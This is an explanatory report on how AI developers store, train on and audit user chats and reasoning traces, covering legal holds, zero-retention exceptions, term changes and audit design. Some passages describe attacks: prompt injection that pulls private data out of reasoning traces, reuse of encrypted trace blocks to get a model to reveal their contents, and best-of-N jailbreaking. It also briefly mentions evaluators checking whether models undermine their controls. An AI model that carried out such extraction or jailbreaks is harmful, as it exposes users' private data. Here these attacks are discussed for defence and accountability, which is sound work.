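| 2 years | The flagged copy | The rated and training copies; the safety scores |
| 5 years | The rated and training copies | The safety scores |
| 7 years | The safety scores | Anything a court has ordered kept, or that Anthropic has anonymised for research |

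Anthropic could therefore keep the last ordinary copy of Ana's words for five years, and a number indicating that she may have broken the rules for seven. Most of these figures are maximums, and all assume that each period starts on the day of the conversation, though Anthropic does not specify this. If Ana had switched training off and not rated the reply, Anthropic could still have kept her words for up to two years because of the flag, and she might never have learned about it.

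At Google, her rated conversation could last up to three years. For OpenAI, no maximum can be calculated, because the company sets no time limit on what it keeps for security and gives no separate period for rated chats. Anthropic's terms look the harshest of the three partly because they contain the most numbers. Anyone comparing developers should count a missing limit as longer than any stated one, or the comparison will favor the developer that published least.

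### What a reasoning trace can contain

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that before answering, Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. Restating a question about a hospital letter means repeating what is in the letter. The reasoning trace can also contain information the user never typed. If Ana lists her father's medicines, the model may infer which illness he has, consider a second illness, and mention neither in its reply. One of these guesses may be wrong, and Ana cannot correct it if she has not seen the trace.

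*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models as personal agents, which use a person's information to carry out tasks. The models answered direct questions and performed simulated tasks, and their reasoning traces frequently contained sensitive user data. Some of this data slipped into their answers, and an attacker could extract more by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. Longer reasoning made the final answers more cautious but put more private data into the traces.

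A newer paper, *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, also finds that traces can expose personal information even when the final answer doesn't, and warns that multi-agent systems may log traces or pass them along. It proposes training models to reason without personal details rather than removing them afterwards. *SALT* tries to steer a model's internal activity away from such details while it reasons, because training or filtering that is too blunt could make the reasoning worse. A developer that filters personal data out of answers but stores unfiltered traces still keeps that data, so users should assume that a trace is at least as sensitive as the chat until developers report using methods like these.

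### Where traces are stored and which promises cover them

The model produces its reasoning trace on the developer's servers, and the product and its settings determine what leaves them. Anthropic never returns the raw trace to API customers. They can request a summary, which a different model writes, so a second system also processes any private facts in the trace. Many newer Claude models return no readable reasoning by default.

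Either way, the customer receives an encrypted copy of the full trace, which Anthropic calls a signature. The customer sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without Anthropic storing the trace. Customers therefore hold text about their own users that they cannot read. The programmer Patrick McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs on his own computer to inspect the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text.

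Encryption protects these copies less well than customers might assume. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, quotes researchers who found that a provider's servers would accept an encrypted trace in a different session, from a different user and with a different model. Without breaking the encryption, they got a weaker model from the same company to write out the trace's contents. This worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Programmers often publish session logs when they ask for help, without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain, so strangers could recover private data from those blocks. AI developers could limit the damage by tying each block to one account, so that their servers reject it from any other. Customers should delete the blocks before sharing a log.

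The published promises mostly leave traces out.

| Product | Do the terms name traces? | Does deletion cover them? | Does export cover them? | Does the training opt-out cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude, personal account | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini, personal account | Yes, as "model thinking steps" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
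| Claude API | Yes | Only zero data retention names them | Summary and encrypted copy, not the raw text | Yes, as part of all retained data |

The Claude API row shows that a few words can close the gap. Anthropic promises never to train on "retained data" without permission, which covers a reasoning trace if the company keeps one. The consumer terms refer to "chats" or "content", so a reader cannot tell whether they cover hidden reasoning. OpenAI's API documentation gives prompts and responses as examples of what its abuse logs contain, which leaves it similarly unclear whether the logs include reasoning.

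Developers have a commercial reason to hide traces, since a competitor could train a model on them. They also have a safety reason to keep some, because a trace may help explain why a model did something harmful. Neither is a reason to conceal how long they keep them:

> Before it answers, the model writes working text that we do not show you in full. It can repeat what you told us and include guesses about you, some of them wrong. We store it with the chat and delete it when we delete the chat. If training is off, we do not train on it. We do not include it when you export your data.

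A company that keeps traces longer than chats, or trains on them separately, would have to write something less comfortable.

### When a court overrides deletion

A legal hold is a duty to preserve data for a court case, and it overrides a company's normal deletion. The largest example for chatbots began when The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and sought ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, including those that users had deleted.

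The court at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. At a conference on 22 January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead asked the company whether it could separate the chats that users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that this would conflict with users' wishes and many privacy laws. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. She did so because OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep this data without an order, and because the news organisations' figures suggested that a significant number of conversations had been deleted.

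According to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, the court denied OpenAI's request to reconsider the order within days of receiving it. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI had never stored.

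OpenAI explained the order to users on 5 June, 23 days after the judge signed it, in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). By then, many had heard from other people that their deleted chats still existed. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes one user's astonished post, which drew more than a million views. OpenAI's terms had always made an exception for legal duties, so the company had not broken a promise, but few users would have guessed that one lawsuit could suspend deletion for most of the product's customers.

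OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue to preserve chats from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users are.

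OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025, and allows only a small, audited legal and security team to access it. The data probably starts in April because deleted chats are erased after a 30-day delay, so chats that users deleted in mid-April had not yet been erased when the judge signed the order. In October 2025 the company said it would not give this data to the newspapers or the court "at this time". It has given no date for deleting the data.

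The newspapers have meanwhile obtained other logs. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million de-identified chats and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025, and the court upheld her decision in January 2026. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations later asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs. Both sides were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question in November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*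 (2026).

A developer cannot rule out another court order to keep data that users expected to be deleted, but it can promise to announce any such hold on the day it begins, unless the court forbids it. It can also promise to list each hold on a public page with its start date, the products and regions it affects, who can read the data and whether it has ended. A user who saw such a notice in May 2025 could have stopped typing things they expected to delete.

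### Zero data retention and its exceptions

The order did not cover API customers with zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only to customers they approve, and Google only on request. It is the strongest promise any of the three makes about storage, but it covers only a default set of features.

OpenAI still stores files, batch jobs and saved conversations until the customer deletes them. It may also hold a processed form of the prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. If its software detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, because the law requires it to report such material. When a request uses Google's search engine to support an answer, Google stores the request for 30 days, and customers cannot turn this off. Anthropic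 keeps batch jobs for 29 days and flagged content for up to two years.

An organisation with zero data retention can accidentally let Anthropic store its data. If it uses a Claude feature that stores data, Anthropic's API accepts the request and stores the data under that feature's own rules. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for American health data, the API normally rejects such requests with an error. Rejection is the better design for both. If the API accepts the request, one engineer who switches on code execution could cause a bank to break a promise to its clients without anybody noticing. Anthropic also has to enable zero data retention for each new organisation separately, even if the organisations share an account.

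### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. By November there were six, including Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts to these models and their outputs for 30 days to look for misuse, wherever customers buy access. The change did not affect personal accounts, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

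Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are invisible in any single request. In what it calls best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. If each version has a 1% chance, 300 versions succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If software checks each request and then deletes it, one person's 300 attempts at the same thing look like unrelated oddities, nearly all of which failed. Keeping a month of requests makes the pattern visible. Espionage and extortion campaigns spread over many accounts are also easier to detect when the requests can be examined together.

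By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as a safety flag. Each time they do, the system records it in a log they cannot alter.

Anthropic predicted in its risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. It later acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that companies in regulated industries found the rule especially difficult. A firm that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its clients and change its contracts. Legal rules may also forbid outsiders to read some of the data, such as lawyers' advice.

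*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, from the research firm Forrester, raises a different worry. It notes that the 30-day window matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and concludes that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility". The matching number is weak evidence, and sharing a model is not the same as sharing customers' prompts. The New York Times case supports a stronger version of the worry, because a court can order a company to keep data it already stores. Anthropic's rule allows it to hold data past 30 days when the law requires.

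*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type of problem and its severity but not the text. In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can send alerts straight to the customer's own staff. Both companies accept that somebody has to store the data for a while, but their systems change who stores it, so the customer may become the one that receives the court order.

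CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default in November 2026 was still to retain data for at least 30 days. Selected customers could use the Fable models without this retention for their own internal applications, but only for a limited time, and Anthropic could withdraw the option.

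The companies' detailed terms also differ less sharply than *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) suggests. OpenAI exempts approved customers from data retention, but it reserves the right to end the exemption for a particular customer and model after written notice. Depending on the case, it may then keep encrypted logs that people do not normally read, or flagged content that its staff can read. Anthropic stores data by default but also exempts some customers.

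Customers who buy Claude through Google also can't be sure whether their retained data leaves Google's cloud. Anthropic writes that it stays there, but Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing it with Anthropic. Both statements are true if Anthropic examines the data in Google's cloud, but neither company says this explicitly.

### How an outsider can tell

Anyone can fill in the retention table from a developer's public pages and then try to write the latest possible deletion date beside each row. The terms need work wherever a row has no date. Reading the consumer, business and programmer pages side by side helps, because a reader can find the conflict over Anthropic's API data only by comparing two of them.

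Users can also test some of a developer's data practices. They can upload an invented document, rate a reply, delete the chat and look for the file elsewhere in the account. After 31 days they can request a copy of their data, asking by name for rated conversations, flagged conversations, safety scores and reasoning traces. If the developer's response includes any of these, the developer keeps them. If it leaves some out, the developer may still keep them, since such a request may not cover de-identified copies. A business with zero data retention can call a feature that the arrangement excludes, using invented data, and see whether the API refuses.

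A regulator or journalist should ask how many chats the developer still holds more than 30 days after users deleted them, and how old the oldest one is. The developer should give separate counts for flagged chats, rated chats, de-identified copies and chats under legal hold. If it cannot produce these figures from its own databases, it does not know whether it is keeping its promise to delete chats within 30 days.

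## Changing the terms for people who already use the product

A company can change its promises about training and storage at any time, and a change can alarm even people who never read the original terms. Unlike new customers, existing customers can compare the new terms with the old ones, and wherever the new terms allow more, it is natural to ask what the company now intends to do.

Licence clauses provoke the worst suspicions. A company needs copyright permission to do even ordinary things with a customer's file. Storing the file means copying it, and making a thumbnail of a photograph arguably creates a new work based on the original. Lawyers therefore ask for permission to copy, display, modify and distribute customers' files, often worldwide and sometimes forever. The same wording can cover training an AI model unless another clause forbids it.

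Zoom in 2023 and Adobe in 2024 found that customers interpreted such clauses as broadly as possible. Each company said it had no plan to do what its customers feared.

### Zoom, August 2023

Zoom, the video-meeting company, changed its online terms in March 2023. The change attracted little attention until 6 August, when the technology site Stack Diary wrote about it. The Markup (2023) quoted the terms, under which customers gave Zoom a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" to use their content for purposes that included "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, [and] testing". Truth or Fiction's *Zoom Privacy Policy, Terms of Service, and AI* quotes a popular tweet, which claimed that Zoom could now train AI on "ALL your data", including private conversations, "unconditionally and irrevocably, with no opt out".

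Zoom's chief product officer, Smita Hashim, replied that the company had wanted to offer services such as meeting recordings without any doubt about its rights. ITPro's *Zoom rejects claims AI training policy is mandatory after users vent confusion* quotes her example of machine learning, which was software that scans webinar invitations for spam and fraud. Her explanation is plausible, because such software needs to process customers' content. But the clause allowed far more than scanning invitations, and customers could not tell which uses Zoom had in mind.

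On Monday 7 August Zoom added a sentence to its terms of service promising not to train its models on audio, video or chat content without the customer's consent. "Sometimes consent could mean you agree to the Terms of Service," said David Brody, a digital rights lawyer, in The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023). By that definition, every customer had already consented. Zoom had also published pictures of a pop-up that asks for consent, but FunnyMonkey (2023), a blog, objected that a company can change its screens without notice and that only the terms bind it. Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, blamed the March changes on an internal "process failure", according to Axios' *Zoom CEO admits mistake as terms-of-service changes raise AI fears* (2023).

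By 11 August Zoom had rewritten the clause again and dropped the condition about consent. Zoom (2023) stated that it does not use customers' audio, video, chat, screen sharing or attachments to train its own or anyone else's AI models. The broad clause had therefore led Zoom to rule out a use of customer data that it might have wanted later.

The terms on Zoom's website still contain that sentence. They also still give Zoom a perpetual licence, but limit it to five kinds of use, such as providing the service and obeying the law. The no-training sentence does not mention usage and diagnostic records, which Zoom says it owns. One permitted use is anything in line with Zoom's privacy statement, and the company reserves the right to change its statements and policies "with or without notice". Changing the privacy statement could widen what Zoom does with customers' content, though it would not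 cancel the promise about training.

There are only slight signs of lasting damage. An undated UNC Charlotte help page, *Is Zoom using content to train its AI (Artificial Intelligence)?*, answers "No" and links to Zoom's explanation. Someone there evidently expected people to keep asking, but that is much weaker evidence of damage than customers leaving would be.

### Adobe, June 2024

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, required customers to accept its updated terms before using its programs. According to *Updated Adobe Terms of Use*, a blog post that gathers reactions, some people apparently could not uninstall Photoshop without agreeing. The terms gave Adobe a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use customers' work, including the right to "create derivative works based on, publicly perform, and translate the Content". Customers suspected that Adobe wanted their work to train its image generators.

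On 10 June, Adobe answered, "We don't train generative AI on customer content," and promised to put this in the terms, according to Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024). The rewritten terms followed about a week later. According to Thacker's *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* (2024), they included plain-English summaries of the main sections and an assurance that Adobe does not scan files stored on customers' own computers. The only exception to the training promise was for work that people sell through Adobe Stock, the company's picture marketplace.

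The new sentence, quoted in No Film School's *Here's Adobe's Updated Terms of Service and Stance on AI* (2024), bars Adobe from using content on a customer's computer or in Adobe's cloud to train "generative AI". On its own, it would not stop Adobe from using that content to train software that recognises objects in photographs.

Old terms that mention "machine learning" can alarm people as much as new terms, since readers now take the phrase to mean chatbots. The same blog post quotes a critic who thought Slack, the workplace messaging service, had made the opposite mistake to Adobe's by failing to update its privacy principles once generative AI arrived.

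### Anthropic, August 2025

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts for training if the user's setting allowed it. It would also keep those users' data for five years instead of 30 days. Anyone who refused would stay on the 30-day period, which Anthropic had introduced in an earlier update. The change applied only to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed.

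Anthropic moved its deadline for existing users from 28 September to 8 October. Its pop-up gave the earlier date, which Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, repeated on 17 September. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) now gives the later date, but it is still dated 28 August and does not mention the earlier deadline. Wheeler recorded 25 September as the day the policy took effect. More time is good for users, but a company that changes a deadline should leave the old one visible.

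Descriptions of the change differed too. Anthropic wrote that it was giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used". Constantinescu (2025), in *Anthropic Shifts Privacy Stance, Lets Users Share Data for AI Training*, reported for the security company Bitdefender that users could now "opt in". King and colleagues described a switch to training on users' data by default unless they turn it off.

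According to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025), Anthropic's pop-up for existing users had a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. An option to "Allow the use of your chats and coding sessions" for training appeared below in smaller print, with its switch already set to on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticised the design for encouraging people to accept without thinking.

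Someone who pressed "Accept" to get back to work, without touching the switch, therefore agreed to both the new terms and training. Anthropic was right that users had a choice, and it went further than many companies by requiring existing users to answer before they could continue using the product after the deadline. But King and colleagues' description is more useful for judging consent, because people rarely change a default.

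Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 300 are happy to share their chats, 300 would refuse, and 400 press "Accept" without reading. Anthropic gets chats from 700 people if the sharing switch is on by default, and from 300 if it is off. We can't tell from either figure what the other 400 want, but they are all counted as willing when the switch starts on.

*Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, Stanford's announcement of the research, unfairly calls this a "quiet change" to the terms. Anthropic published an announcement, emailed its users and showed them a pop-up, but the question it asked them was badly designed.

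### Quiet and retroactive changes in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main limit on such changes is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a blog post published in February, warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data more freely, for example for AI training, and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms (quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data*, 2024).

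The post cites a case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. The FTC charged it with changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with other companies, without notifying the customers or getting their consent. The principle is that a company must still keep the promises it made when it collected data, for that data, even if it later rewrites its policy.

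The FTC's blog post on quiet changes to terms is not law, and it dates from a previous administration. In 2025 the FTC removed four years of business guidance, including material on AI, according to Common Dreams. The agency's Technology Blog still listed the post in May 2026.

Recent enforcement is a better guide to whether the principle still holds. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegations that OkCupid had broken its privacy policy by giving an unrelated company photos of nearly three million users. "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make," its head of consumer protection said. The settlement bans the companies from misrepresenting how they use personal data or what their privacy controls do, though the announcement mentions no fine. OkCupid had not rewritten its terms, so the case supports only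 the part of the 2024 warning about breaking an existing promise.

The other half, about unfairness, looks weaker. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the agency now avoids broad theories that might burden AI development and concentrates on companies that mislead people. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers. Under the proposal, a company could avoid deceiving people by disclosing what it does, but not in fine print or buried in its terms. The proposal concerns accuracy rather than privacy, but it suggests that the FTC would give little credit to a training clause that users could find only by reading the whole agreement.

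An American developer is therefore fairly safe if it announces a change clearly and applies it only to new data, even if training is on by default, but not if it silently extends new terms to old chats.

### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about using data for new purposes. A company must tell people before it uses their personal data for a new purpose. Unless they consent, it must also consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking into account how sensitive the data is and what people could expect.

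Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent under the GDPR, so a training switch that is on by default does not obtain consent. But a company can rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, and Wheeler notes that Anthropic's new policy does this. The company must then weigh its interests against the user's and let people object. In Europe, a training switch that is on by default is best understood as a way to object.

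Under European consumer law, a clause may also be unfair if it lets a company unilaterally change a consumer contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. Whether a court would strike down a particular change to training terms depends on the clause and the notice given. The rules may change, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR to clarify that companies can rely on legitimate interests for AI. Anyone drafting new terms should check the law in force on the day they take effect.

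### A procedure for widening the terms

When a company changes its terms to let it do more with people's data, it needs to decide how to handle notice, wording, consent, data it already holds, and users who want to leave. A change that only restricts the company needs little more than an announcement.

Zoom's terms promise at least 30 days' notice of a price rise, but for most other changes the company can post a new version and treat continued use as agreement. Users should get at least 30 days' notice of a change in data use too, counted from when each of them receives the message. Business customers may need several months because they have made promises to their own clients, a problem that Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule exposed. King and colleagues found that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy but not about changes to the supporting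 pages, which contain many of the training rules. Companies should decide whom to email based on a change's effect, whichever document it appears in.

**Side-by-side text.** The message should quote the old rule beside the new one, so that users do not depend on a stranger's screenshot. For a change like Anthropic's, it could read:

| | Until 30 September | From 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Training | We train on your chats only if you turn this on or report a chat to us | We train on your new chats if you agree below |
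| Storage | We delete a chat within 30 days after you delete it | If you agree, we also keep a training copy for up to 5 years |

A broad licence needs its limit in the same paragraph. Zoom and Adobe could have avoided much of the trouble with something like this, if it was true:

> We need this licence to store your files and show them to the people you choose. It does not allow us to train AI models on them.

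Continued use of a product is reasonable evidence that someone accepts a new postal address or a clearer definition in its terms, but poor evidence that they agree to training on their data. The company should ask about training separately from the terms, with two buttons of equal size and neither answer selected in advance. Until a user answers, the old rule should apply. The company will collect less data, and some people will still press a button at random, but it will be able to defend the answers it gets.

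The simplest rule for old data is to keep the promise that applied when users sent it. To do this, a company has to record the terms and training setting in force when each message was sent. Anthropic's rule for resumed chats is less protective. Someone who reopens an old chat to ask one more question appears to bring the whole conversation under the new terms, including messages they sent when Anthropic did not train on chats by default. Applying the new terms only to new messages would avoid this. If the company wants the older messages too, it should ask for them separately and say which dates the request covers.

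People who reject the new terms should be able to download their chats and files, and then delete them, without accepting anything first. Adobe customers had to get past an acceptance screen to reach the programs they used to open their own work. Zoom gives customers 30 days after their contract ends to retrieve their content. That is a sensible minimum for chatbots too, starting when the new terms take effect. The company should also confirm that it won't keep people's data longer because they left.

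### How an outsider can tell

Anyone can check a company's summary of changes to its terms against the dated versions that Open Terms Archive and similar projects keep. If the summary omits a clause that gives the company more rights, the notice was inadequate. A developer that publishes its own archive of old terms, with the dates each version applied, makes this check easier and is harder to accuse of hiding something.

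An outsider can also prepare for the next change by keeping two test accounts. They accept whatever appears as quickly as possible on one, and ignore every message until the deadline on the other. The settings pages will then show what happens to a hurried user and to an absent one. The outsider should also try to export a chat from the second account before answering the prompt about the new terms.

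The most revealing question to ask the company is how many existing users had training turned on after the change, and how many of those users had used the setting themselves.

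## Letting outsiders check: audits, attestations and technical guarantees

Terms, change histories and retention tables all come from the developer. Someone who doubts them needs evidence from another party, or a system that stops the developer from reading the data. The table lists six kinds of assurance, starting with the one that can prove least.

| Assurance | Who checks | What they see | What they may publish | What stays unproven |
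|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody | Only the text | Anything | Whether it is true |
| Contract | The customer, if the contract allows an audit | Mostly logs and reports that the developer supplies | Usually nothing | What happened to a particular chat |
| Security certificate | A firm that the developer pays | Evidence about the listed controls | The certificate; customers can often read the full report in confidence | Anything outside the list, often including opt-outs |
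| Regulator's inquiry | A public authority | Whatever it can legally demand | A decision, sometimes without business secrets | What the developer has done since |
| Audit of the training systems | An outside auditor | Settings, training records and code | Whatever the agreement allows | Failures too rare for the sample to catch |
| A design that keeps the developer out | The user's device, and researchers who inspect the software | Which software the server is running | Everything they find | Hardware flaws, and data that goes elsewhere |

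The order is approximate, because a regulator has stronger powers than a private auditor but usually investigates once, after something has gone wrong, whereas an auditor can return every year.

### Contracts and certificates

A contract gives a business customer grounds to sue over a breach, but few ways to detect one. Wu notes in *"We Don't Train on Your Data" Is a Promise* that large customers can get administrative logs, retention settings and sometimes audit reports, but cannot search the developer's systems themselves. Some contracts include a right to audit the supplier's records. According to the Oversight Institute's *Right to Audit*, suppliers often resist this and instead offer a SOC report or an ISO certificate, which is narrower than an audit and often covers a single point in time.

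SOC 2 is an American standard under which an accounting firm examines a company's controls, the procedures meant to keep its systems safe. In a Type I report, the firm gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether they worked over several months, for example by picking 25 former employees and checking that each lost access on time. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but privacy is optional, so a developer can truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report even if no accountant has looked at how it handles personal data.

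ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar approach to AI systems, including the data companies use to build them. Certifiers visit every year and renew the certificate every three years. They check that the company identifies its risks, makes someone responsible for each, and corrects problems. A developer that loses one opt-out in a thousand could still meet these requirements.

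A developer could make its SOC 2 report far more useful by adding one control that the accountants would then have to test: "We do not select a chat for training if the user's training setting was off when they sent it."

Regulators can investigate a developer without its agreement. Data protection authorities can demand access to personal data, premises and equipment under the GDPR, and the FTC can order a company to hand over documents.

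### A test that needed nobody's permission

Outsiders can sometimes learn a lot without inside access. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies that run AI models, had labelled some of those companies as offering zero data retention. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos tested popular AI services by sending them nearly two million prompts, each containing a unique link and working credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. When somebody used a key, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

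Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the planted keys within hours. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used the planted material, often from prompts Dragos had marked for zero data retention.

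OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Some of these removals were precautionary. OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continually. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on anoni.net.

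A login key planted in a prompt can expose a breach that the provider has missed, but an unused key proves little. A thief may never try it, and a developer can train on the prompt without logging in to anything. To check for training, somebody has to see the training records.

### The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2026 both companies began admitting embedded assessors, outside researchers who work on a developer's own systems, often in its offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

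On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
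- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of these assessors is responsible for checking what happens to user data. They examine how models behave and whether the developer would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic's announcement is likewise about the risks of building its models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment, so the omission is not limited to two companies. A developer that mentions its embedded assessors when asked about opt-outs has not answered the question.

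The assessors may still come across user data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering them access to training data where their work requires it, and Transluce can read many transcripts from earlier training runs. If any of this comes from users' chats, the assessors are another group who may read them, and nobody has asked them to check the chats against the users' settings.

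Even on model safety, OpenAI gives outsiders less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, can request redactions, and does not let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

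Some of the terms of Transluce's and Apollo's work with OpenAI would suit a data audit. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It sends its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions.

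### Drafting an audit commitment

A developer could publish something like this.

| Term | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Scope | An outside auditor will check whether we have trained on chats from personal accounts that had training turned off, whether we delete chats on time, and whose staff have opened them. |
| Sample | The auditor will compare every chat on our list for training with the setting in force when the user sent it. It will also open at least 3,000 accounts that we cannot recognise, turn training off, and search the list for their chats. |
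| Access | The auditor can see the settings history, the full list of chats eligible for training, the training sets, the deletion and access logs, and the code that selects chats. It can question our engineers. |
| Frequency | The audit takes place every year, and again within 60 days of any change to how we store the setting. |
| Publication | The auditor publishes its report and lists anything we refused to show it. We can ask it to remove personal data and security details, but not findings. |
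| Remedy | If the auditor finds a failure, we will tell the affected users within 30 days, publish their number, remove their chats from any training set we have not used, and name any model we have already trained on them. |

The auditor's program has to run before the developer de-identifies the chats, and the 30-day holding period suggested earlier would leave time for this.

The auditor uses test accounts as well as comparing every record because the developer supplies the records. If chats also reach a training set by a second route that the developer has forgotten, the official list could still show no problems. Chats from test accounts that the developer cannot recognise might then appear in a training set but not on the list.

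### What 3,000 accounts can prove

Suppose the auditor finds no chats from its 3,000 opted-out accounts on the list. If a share p of all opted-out accounts had failed, the chance of so clean a result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of accounts tested gives this limit. Across 50 million opted-out accounts, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 50,000 failures, as many as the faulty update in the earlier example caused.

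| Accounts tested, no failures | Failure rate is below about | Failures still possible among 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 |
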